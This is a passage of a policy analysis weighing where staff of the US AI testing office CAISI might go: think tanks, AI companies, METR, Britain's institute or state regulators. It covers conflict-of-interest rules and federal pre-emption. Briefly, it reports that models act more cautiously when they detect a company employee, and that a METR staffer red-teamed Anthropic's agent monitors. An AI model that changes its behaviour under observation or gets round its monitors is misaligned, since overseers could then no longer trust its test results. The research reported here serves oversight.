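Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET do not show that its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Its main example of a policy that suited Anthropic is the chip restrictions. Its evidence is a letter Anthropic sent in 2025, about four years after Buchanan moved to the White House, asking the Trump administration to keep them. The letter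 shows that Anthropic and Buchanan agreed on the restrictions, but not that either worked for the other.

Still, Moskovitz took the appearance of a conflict seriously enough to transfer his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. Former CAISI staff would have more reason to worry about a conflict than Buchanan, who worked on chip policy, because they would be returning to test models from Anthropic and its competitors. Burns's removal suggests that a link to Anthropic can already lead to someone losing a job at CAISI. Blum notes that American law does not require think tanks to reveal their donors, but an evaluator who plans to return would be wise to choose one that does, and whose donors have no stake in the companies CAISI tests.

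CSET's people did not bring a testing team with them. NIST had to recruit one later, for the AI Safety Institute.

### The America First Policy Institute and Project 2025

Two officials from Trump's first administration, Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, started the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) soon after his 2020 defeat. It became known in Washington as the "cabinet in waiting", according to ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025). Heritage organised Project 2025, which produced a new *Mandate for Leadership* and, as ProPublica reported, a database of more than 10,000 job candidates vetted for loyalty to Trump's cause.

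Several organisations have counted how many of these people Trump hired, and their totals differ because they counted different groups. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, an advocacy group hostile to both AFPI and Project 2025, counts only senior AFPI figures and direct contributors to the Project 2025 book. Axios' *Top Trump picks have ties to Project 2025* (2024) covers only the book's authors and contributors. Newsweek's count, relayed in *ICYMI* (2025) by the Democratic campaign group American Bridge, adds the project's instructors and the founders of its partner groups. DeSmog's *MAPPED* (2025) includes officials who had only donated to a partner group or worked with one. Sindelar (2026), AFPI's interim president, gives the organisation's own figure in *AFPI Marks Fifth Anniversary, Highlighting a Year of Action and Results*.

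| Source of the count | Whom it covers | Number in the second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Former AFPI leaders and staff | 27, probably an undercount |
| Sindelar | AFPI alumni at any level, by April 2026 | More than 96 |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Contributors to the Project 2025 book | 17 |
| Axios | Authors and contributors whom Trump nominated | At least 18 |
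| American Bridge, from Newsweek | Contributors, instructors and founders of partner groups | At least 31 |
| DeSmog | Senior officials with any link to a Project 2025 group | More than 50 |

Even AFPI's own figure of 96 is less than 2.5% of the 4,000 posts. The share was much higher among cabinet officials, eight of whom had held staff or board roles at AFPI, according to DeSmog.

None of these counts shows that a think tank got anyone a job. Media Matters' *The Trump administration personnel with ties to Project 2025* reports that 144 of the project's 267 contributors had worked in Trump's first administration. Tom Homan, who had run Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence, might well have returned to government without Project 2025.

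The pace of appointments is better evidence that outside preparation helped. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) found that Trump announced 163 appointments before his second inauguration, against 72 before his first. On Inauguration Day he sent the Senate 66 nominations, 30 more than any other president since 1981. The study credits months of recruiting, vetting and training by outside organisations. It names AFPI, Heritage and the Center for Renewing America as the groups Trump had trusted with planning. Kratsios was among the first-term officials who came back.

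After this fast start, nominations slowed every quarter. Trump withdrew 54 of them in the first year, about 12% of the total, partly because his personnel office had vetted candidates badly. Brookings also found that his team had put loyalty above everything else. A list of candidates chosen mainly for loyalty would be little use for finding someone who can tell whether an AI model would help a person make anthrax.

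Project 2025 also showed that a candidate can disown a plan. In July 2024, as its proposals became an embarrassment to his campaign, Trump wrote that he had "no idea who is behind it". His campaign reportedly threatened to keep people associated with the project out of the administration. The Intercept (2024) found that Heritage quietly changed the entries of four contributors that month. In NPR's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026), the historian Tevi Troy said that Trump's attacks had only made the project more "radioactive", and that Trump could have dismissed it as routine think-tank work.

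The contributors lost little in the end. Trump hired many of them, and in June 2026 Heritage claimed in a fundraising email that he had put 53% of their proposals into effect, as Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) reported. AFPI claims nearly 91% for its own agenda, but counts proposals that the administration has only "advanced". Former CAISI staff who signed a detailed plan for regulating AI could face the same treatment in 2028, from a candidate who might be less forgiving afterwards.

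### Appointees and engineers

These think tanks gave new presidents political appointees, written plans and introductions. The best example of colleagues entering together is the Education Department in 2025, where Trump gave senior posts to at least six people from AFPI. They became the secretary, the chief of staff, two deputy chiefs of staff, a senior lawyer and a deputy assistant secretary for policy. They took charge of an existing workforce, in a department that some of them wanted to close.

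A group like that could run CAISI, but the testing would still depend on engineers and biologists with clearances and access to models. A president can appoint a department's chief of staff on the first day, while engineers usually have to go through ordinary federal hiring.

None of the think tanks in these cases handed a government a functioning technical team. The RAND Corporation comes closest. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* describes it as almost totally dependent on government contracts, and Blum puts its contracts with government and business at several hundred million dollars. RAND's researchers do technical work for federal agencies but remain RAND employees. A similar organization could test AI models under contract if its staff had clearances and the companies agreed. The government would have that expertise only while it paid for it, and would still have few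 people of its own able to check the work.

Congress has tried relying on outsiders. In 1995 its new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions, and cut several other sources of neutral advice. Heritage had argued for cuts to Congress's experts in a late-1980s book with a foreword by Newt Gingrich, who led the House when the cuts happened. Fagan found that testimony by partisan think tanks then rose sharply. He suspects that members preferred witnesses who would not tell them that their bills would fail. The think tanks' testimony did not replace the neutral advice Congress had lost.

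A think tank could supply some of the authority that CAISI's staff lack. But an appointee who returned from a think tank and lifted the halt on publication would have much less to publish if most of the evaluators had also left for think tanks.

### If the favoured party loses again

Most of these organisations had to wait years for a sympathetic administration. The Center for American Progress was a year old when the Democrats lost the 2004 election, and it waited until 2009. AFPI waited four years. If the president who takes office in 2029 is as hostile to AI testing as the administration of early 2025 was, the next chance to return to government would come in January 2033. An evaluator who resigned in December 2026 would by then have been away for six years, and one who left in February 2025 for almost eight.

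Think tanks cope well with long waits because they can replace the people they lose. When Rollins joined Trump's cabinet, AFPI made Greg Sindelar interim president and gave senior jobs to two officials from Trump's first administration. Sindelar spoke of planning "100 years down the road", according to Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025).

Policy ideas can last even longer. In the late 1980s Heritage developed the idea of requiring everyone to buy health insurance, and about twenty years later a Democratic president made it law over Heritage's opposition. A good plan for CAISI's budget and legal powers might still be useful in 2033, but tests designed for the models of 2026 almost certainly would not be, and the people who write them would need to work regularly with newer models to keep up.

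An evaluator also cannot be sure which party to wait for. Budd and Obernolte are both Republicans, and a Republican successor to Trump might share their wish to see the office continue, but would be unlikely to recruit from the Center for American Progress. An evaluator at a think tank that both parties hire from would have a chance of returning to government whichever party wins in 2028, but Blum reports that some of the older institutes are now questioning their non-partisan tradition.

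## The case for leaving to work at AI companies and independent evaluators

An evaluator who joins an AI company could keep up with newer models, which think-tank researchers have trouble doing. Company staff use each model before anyone else, have far more computing power than CAISI can afford, and earn more. Outside testing groups offer some of the same advantages. The best known is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

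### Why skill might last longer near the models

CAISI also tests unreleased models, so the companies' advantage is what their staff see earlier in a model's development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with an employee's access who can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to the people building it. According to METR's *Updates*, the organization was arguing by January 2025 that tests before release were an inadequate basis for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it.

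Test methods also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Its researchers gave models the same tasks and changed only the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but models reasoned for longer and gave more cautious answers when the user was presented as an AI company employee. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that newer models no longer do this. An evaluator who relied on that clue and then spent a year away would find on returning that it was no longer available.

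This is a good reason to prefer an AI company or METR to a think tank, but a weaker reason to leave CAISI, whose staff also work with new models every month.

### Where CAISI's leaders went

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic as head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's short profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. Meyer reported that, on leaving government, she said no other federal group matched the institute's technical skill. Her new job is about putting AI to good use, so it does little to preserve that skill. But Kelly had come from economic policy at the White House, and her departure meant the loss of a leader rather than someone who tested models.

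In 2024 the Commerce Department named five other senior figures in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One of them was the political philosopher Rob Reich. By March 2025 he was referring to his institute work in the past tense and giving Stanford as his main appointment (Reich 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*).

Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, stayed much longer, but by September 2026 he had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Curi does not mention whether he had resigned from CAISI. Without a waiver, federal law would bar a serving official on that board from working on matters that affect OpenAI's finances, so he has either left or can no longer do much of the job. He was the most prominent evaluator to stay through the change of president, so the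 case for staying is weaker without him.

Christiano's earlier career better supports the case for working outside. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded, and became independent in late 2023. He joined the government a few months later. People also move between companies and evaluators. Curi, for example, mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. But Collin Burns's four days as CAISI's director show that moving from a company into government can go badly.

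None of these senior people joined a non-profit evaluator, and the careers of junior staff, who do most of the testing, are harder to track.

### What METR can test, and on whose terms

METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, which makes it about the size of CAISI. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is seven times CAISI's annual appropriation, although donors may pay it over several years. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

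In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR also investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and its president testified about it to the Senate.

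In October, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access comparable to an employee's, much deeper than METR had before. The company cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. CAISI's staff, by contrast, are still under the publication halt. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess.

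Anthropic can still remove confidential information from METR's reports, but METR can disclose any removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

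The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

All this access, like CAISI's, depends on the companies' consent. It also makes METR a target for attackers, who stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the group sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. These safeguards are private, and a group that relies on them cannot do the classified testing that CAISI does for national security.

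### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute offers work on frontier models inside a government that wants it done, which neither METR nor an AI company can offer. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Transformer. The institute has an agreement with CAISI to share research and model testing, so someone who moved there might keep working with former colleagues.

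The first difficulty is nationality, because CAISI employs only US citizens and British civil service jobs are normally open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the country, and to some Europeans. The institute has encouraged people outside these groups to apply because it can sometimes make exceptions. Security vetting is a harder obstacle. The institute prefers staff who can pass Britain's counter-terrorist check, which normally requires three years' residence. The next level of vetting normally requires five. An American who moved to London in January 2027 would reach three years in January 2030, a year after the next inauguration.

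American secrecy rules still apply to an evaluator who moves to Britain. An official who has held a clearance has signed a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information, and British vetting does not cancel it. The two offices can exchange results under their agreement, but a former CAISI employee cannot pass them on personally. For one year after leaving, a senior official also may not represent a foreign government before US agencies or help it try to influence them. Britain's Official Secrets Act would then restrict what the same person could disclose after returning to the United States.

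An evaluator who returned to government could bring back up-to-date skills but few of the results of their work. No general ban prevents someone from returning to federal civilian work after a job with an ally, but the job would come up when they next applied for a clearance.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The Trump administration may be about to create many more jobs outside government. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The companies also promised to form internal safety teams by then, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027.

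These dates implement the accord that the companies signed in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

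Even so, six of the world's richest technology companies now need people who can judge AI models, and few such people exist. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. That is at least $200 million a year from each company, or twenty times CAISI's appropriation. If the other five companies spend a fraction of that, a private evaluation profession could grow quickly, and former CAISI staff would be obvious recruits. A president in 2029 would then have many more candidates for government jobs than exist now, but in the meantime CAISI would find it harder to keep its staff.

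Who gets the work will shape what kind of profession this becomes. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. METR's critics have pointed out that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. Larger firms such as Booz Allen, a government contractor, already evaluate AI for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many current tests measure only performance and miss other problems, such as how often a model writes insecure software.

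An auditor that depends on a company's fee has a reason to be lenient, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) wrote of a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question of who audits the auditors, raised in the article's summary, still needs an answer.

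The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors. Frontier companies would have to use one, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Disagreement over another part of the bill all but ended its chances of passing in the current Congress, according to Transformer. If a later Congress revives the idea, CAISI will need enough expert staff of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one.

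### The rules on leaving and coming back

Federal law lets an evaluator leave for almost any of these jobs and later return, but the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes and the executive branch's ethics regulations restrict what the person can do before and after the move.

| Rule | What it requires | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Matters the official worked on | After leaving, no contact with the government on anyone else's behalf to influence a contract, investigation or similar matter between specific parties | Permanently |
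| Matters the official supervised | The same ban, for matters under the official's responsibility in the last year of service | Two years after leaving |
| Contact with the old agency | No requests to it for official action on anyone else's behalf; senior officials only | One year after leaving a senior post |
| Financial interests | No government work on matters that would affect shares held by the official, a spouse or a minor child | As long as they hold the shares |
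| Former employer | Standing aside from matters to which it is a party, where a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless the agency gives permission | One year after leaving the employer |
| Special payments | Standing aside from a former employer's matters if it made an unusual payment of over $10,000 because of the government job | Two years after the payment |
| Outside pay | No salary from a company for doing the government job | Throughout government service |

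The first three rules restrict ordinary evaluators less than they might expect. Someone who had worked on CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic could join Anthropic and work on its models the next day, but probably could never lobby the government over that agreement. The law also allows former officials to supply purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. The one-year ban on approaching the old agency applies only to officials paid above a threshold, which was about $195,000 in 2025 before any addition for local living costs.

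Shares are a bigger obstacle to returning to government. The regulations let an official work on a matter involving a listed company while holding up to $15,000 of its shares, but there is no such allowance for shares in an unlisted company, which can also be hard to sell. In October 2026 Anthropic was planning to list its shares that year at a valuation of over $2 trillion, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A listing would make it easier for employees to sell. An official who must sell can first ask for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax on the gain if the money goes into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days.

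A one-year recusal matters more in a small office. An Anthropic engineer who joined CAISI on 20 January 2029 might be unable to test Anthropic's models until January 2030. In a team of five, a fifth of the staff would then be unavailable to test models from one of the most important developers. The engineer could avoid this by leaving Anthropic in January 2028 and working at an independent evaluator for the year before joining CAISI.

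The rules might also become stricter. An executive order by Joe Biden required political appointees to pledge to avoid matters involving their former employers for two years. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but a successor could restore it.

Unlike the other obstacles to returning to government, lower pay does not go away after a waiting period. Most career federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, and the government cannot match company shares. Someone who has spent two years at a company may have a mortgage that depends on a company salary. METR's staff are better placed to return, since METR takes no money from AI companies and has no shares to give. They would still have to check their own investments and recuse themselves from matters involving METR for a year.

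### Whether company staff learn to serve the company

Even a former employee who has sold every share may still think like the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk at the company and join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were discussing outside evaluators, but employees face more pressure because their promotion and wealth depend on the company.

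METR's early reports are some evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because its staff disagreed publicly with Anthropic three weeks after the company announced METR's new access. But three weeks gave them little time to form friendships at Anthropic, and they did not need the company's approval for their next job. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad also raises the question of whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight at all.

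Chiodo also said that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role, which is an argument for company experience. An audit team with no one who has trained a large model can't properly check how the developer trained one. Anthropic says its own research institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and as long as that is true, a government testing office with no former builders will miss things.

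Former employees could not hand that information over, because confidentiality agreements would still bind them. But they would know which internal tests and incident reports a company is likely to have, so CAISI could ask for those by name.

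## The case for moving to state governments

CAISI can only ask AI companies for incident reports, but a state can require them by law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and each has assigned a public office to collect the disclosures that developers must make. An evaluator who joined one of those offices would still work for the public, with legal authority that CAISI lacks and a salary that the president cannot cut off.

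### What companies must hand over

The three laws are very similar. All apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and must report to the state, though the reporting terms differ somewhat. The table is based on law firms' summaries: McGuireWoods (2025) and Mayer Brown (2025) on California, Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* on New York, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) on Illinois.

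| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office under the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
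| Risks from models in use inside the company | Periodic confidential summaries | Summaries | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | The office and the attorney general | Attorney general |

The summaries of internal risk would probably interest an evaluator most. They can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used, and METR thinks testing before release comes too late for that stage. Unlike CAISI, a state office doesn't depend on a company's goodwill for its information, but it gets only the company's own account of the risk. None of the three laws requires a developer to give the state a model to test.

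Illinois comes closest to checking that account. A large developer must hire an auditor with proven competence in frontier model safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the audit mainly assesses whether the company has complied with the law, and the state receives only a redacted report. The developer must also publish a redacted copy, so a state employee may learn little more from it than a journalist could. An evaluator who wants to see the full evidence would do better to work for the auditor.

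Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These sums are small for the companies concerned, but CAISI has no power to fine anyone.

California may also share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a state official could help former colleagues at CAISI without breaking any confidence. But the same law lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, if Cal OES accepts it as roughly equivalent or stricter. The statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, doesn't require that federal standard to include reporting to California. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives. If Washington adopted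 strict reporting rules, the states might stop receiving the reports.

### Who reads the filings

In California, the reports go to Cal OES, an agency better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, with most of the money going to grants and special programmes, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). None of the agency's nine divisions is devoted to AI, and the totals don't show how many people work on SB 53. The state's openings in spring 2026 included one for a California-licensed lawyer, at $144,000 to $193,000 a year.

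New York has been building a dedicated team. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to enforce the state's growing set of technology laws. The following month, the acting head of the Department of Financial Services told legislators that DIGIT would be a stand-alone office and that her department would support it (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The team for the RAISE Act is part of DIGIT.

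That team reportedly has a budget of $9 million, nearly as much as CAISI's appropriation. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs $350,000 a year, and at that rate the money would pay for about 25 people. It is unlikely to pay for 25 evaluators, because the team's deputy director is to manage "AI experts, analysts, project managers" and other staff, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education*. The budget probably has to cover filing systems and contractors too.

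In August 2026 the office was also still looking for someone to run its operations, with applications due on 17 September, fifteen weeks before the law takes effect (New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education* (2026)). Anyone leaving CAISI at the end of 2026 could therefore help shape how the office works, which would be much harder at an established agency.

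Illinois's staffing is harder to judge before its law, SB 315, takes effect. Its agency will read the summaries and incident reports, but private auditors will do the more technical work.

No former CAISI employee is publicly known to have joined any of the three offices, so staff deciding whether to move have no known example from their own agency to learn from. That could change quickly, because the offices are new. Some former staff of 18F, a federal technology unit that closed in 2025, now work for state governments.

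### What a state cannot offer

The most obvious loss is access to classified information. California's and Illinois's agencies both handle homeland security, so some of their employees probably have federal clearances. But the federal government decides who gets a clearance and what the holder sees, and it has little need to show a state official the results of the National Security Agency's tests on AI models. An evaluator whose work depends on knowing what foreign hackers can already do would lose access to much of that information.

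Computing power is another gap. SB 53 sets up CalCompute, a consortium meant to support safe and fair AI development, but puts it in the Government Operations Agency, separate from the office that receives incident reports. Even with enough computing power, California would need an agreement with a developer before it could run the tests that CAISI runs on unreleased models. It could test downloadable models without an agreement, as a think tank could.

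Pay is less of an obstacle for someone already in government, because a state can roughly match federal salaries, though neither can match an AI company's. New York offered $127,507 to $160,911 for the operations job, plus $4,000 for working in or around New York City. The deputy director's range went up to about $214,000. CAISI advertised a research scientist's job at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025 (NIST (2025)).

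Job security may be worse in state government. The operations manager in New York "would serve at the pleasure of the appointing authority", so the state can dismiss that person without giving a reason. The governor's appointments office must also approve the hire. A career employee at CAISI who has completed probation has stronger formal protection. Moving to a state protects an evaluator from a hostile president, but a hostile governor could do more damage with less effort.

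### The threat of pre-emption

A president cannot dismiss New York's staff, but Congress could take away most of their work by overriding state law with federal law (pre-emption). The Trump administration has been trying to do the same without Congress, so far with little success.

Its main instrument is Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, and was the only agency with an 11 March deadline to meet it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Commerce Department still had not published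 its list of onerous laws in late June, and this delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission's part of the plan. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI laws than before. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the commission argued that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. The group's director, Alan Butler, had made the same objection to the executive order. The policy statement would not itself repeal any state law, and a court would still have to accept the commission's argument.

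A state may retreat from its AI law before a court rules on it, as Colorado did. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which in EPIC's view removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the deciding factor, since the law already had critics within the state. Either way, an official who had moved to Colorado to enforce those requirements would have lost much of the job.

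Congress has the clearest power to override the states but has so far declined to use it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress later left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, the House draft that would have put CAISI in charge of licensing auditors, included a three-year ban on state rules for developing models. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-empting state law a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption clause would make it do more harm than good.

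The FRONTIER Act is a narrower but more serious threat to the three offices. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The three state laws cover these subjects, so the offices that administer them would have little left to administer. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal law.

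The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The next House will have a Democratic majority, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. That would be much safer for the state offices, but someone would have to decide whether a single provision, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, makes a whole law more protective.

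Any such bill would need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is quite different from a floor that leaves stricter state laws in place. If the two sides cannot agree, the state offices will probably still be working in January 2029. A compromise could close them much sooner, and anyone joining one now takes that risk.

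### What states managed in public health

States have already tried to make up for a weakened federal agency in public health. In March 2025 the US health department announced 10,000 layoffs, including many at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That August the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, and several senior officials, including chief medical officer Debra Houry, resigned in protest.

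California, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance in early September, and Hawaii soon joined. New York, Massachusetts and several of their neighbours announced a similar group for the Northeast later that month. In October fifteen Democratic governors set up the Governors Public Health Alliance, with Mandy Cohen, who ran the CDC under Biden, among its advisers. In December California brought in Monarez and Houry, who had each left the federal government less than four months earlier, to advise on a new public health network.

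The states replaced the CDC's vaccine advice quickly. Within two weeks of its launch, the West Coast alliance issued its own recommendations on COVID-19, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. California also changed its law to require insurers to cover the vaccines its own health department recommended. In New York, Asrow told legislators in the same February 2026 testimony that Hochul wanted the state to be able to set its own immunisation standards.

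They could do this because vaccine advice is based largely on published studies, which medical societies were already reviewing. The alliances could not replace the CDC's funding, much of which goes to state and local health departments. They also could not replace its national disease surveillance, its specialised laboratories or the federal programme that buys vaccines for about half of American children. Monarez and Houry brought their judgement and contacts to California, but the federal government kept the data and the laboratories.

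AI offices are in a weaker position than health departments were. Every state already employed epidemiologists and ran a public health laboratory, and the alliances could pool what their members had. No state had an AI testing laboratory to contribute. The alliances' experience suggests that states could issue good guidance on AI risks within months if they hired a few people from CAISI, but would struggle for much longer to test a frontier model themselves.

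### Whether the work prepares people to return

The job advertisements describe different kinds of work. CAISI wanted its research scientist to improve evaluation techniques and invent new ones where necessary. New York wanted its operations manager to review filings, prepare annual reports, plan budgets and oversee contractors. Candidates for the New York job needed demonstrated knowledge of AI systems and ten years' work experience. Only three of those years had to involve technology, and a law degree could count as six years of experience.

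An engineer could spend two years in that job without trying to make a model reveal a dangerous ability. They would learn to notice when a company's account of a risk left something out, and how several developers describe the same problem. Those skills are useful to a testing team, but the job would do no more than one at a think tank to keep an evaluator's methods current. The "AI experts" on New York's team might do more technical work, though without CAISI's access to unreleased models.

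State experience would be more useful to CAISI staff who manage relationships with companies or explain technical results to officials. They would return having dealt with the same developers under a binding law. But CAISI might have little use for that experience if it still relied on voluntary agreements.

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. If Congress passed something like it, the new office would need staff who already knew what counts as a reportable incident and how to tell a thorough filing from an evasive one. By January 2029, California's staff would have three years' experience of this work and New York's would have two, while hardly anyone else in American government would have any. If the federal law emptied the state offices, it could also give their staff a reason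 to move to Washington. They would still need engineers there to test the models.

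## The case for dividing the work and preparing a return

No single place an evaluator might move to could supply a whole testing office by 2029, but if all of CAISI's staff stayed, the office would lack much of what people can learn elsewhere. This suggests that the staff should make the choice as a group, with some staying, others leaving for different places, and everyone preparing to rebuild quickly.

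Each team has about five people, so the harm a resignation does depends on how many have already left. The first cyber specialist to leave for METR might learn more there than the team loses, but the fourth would leave one colleague to run every cyber test. Officials who decide alone can't weigh this properly, and if each assumes the others will stay, the whole team could leave.

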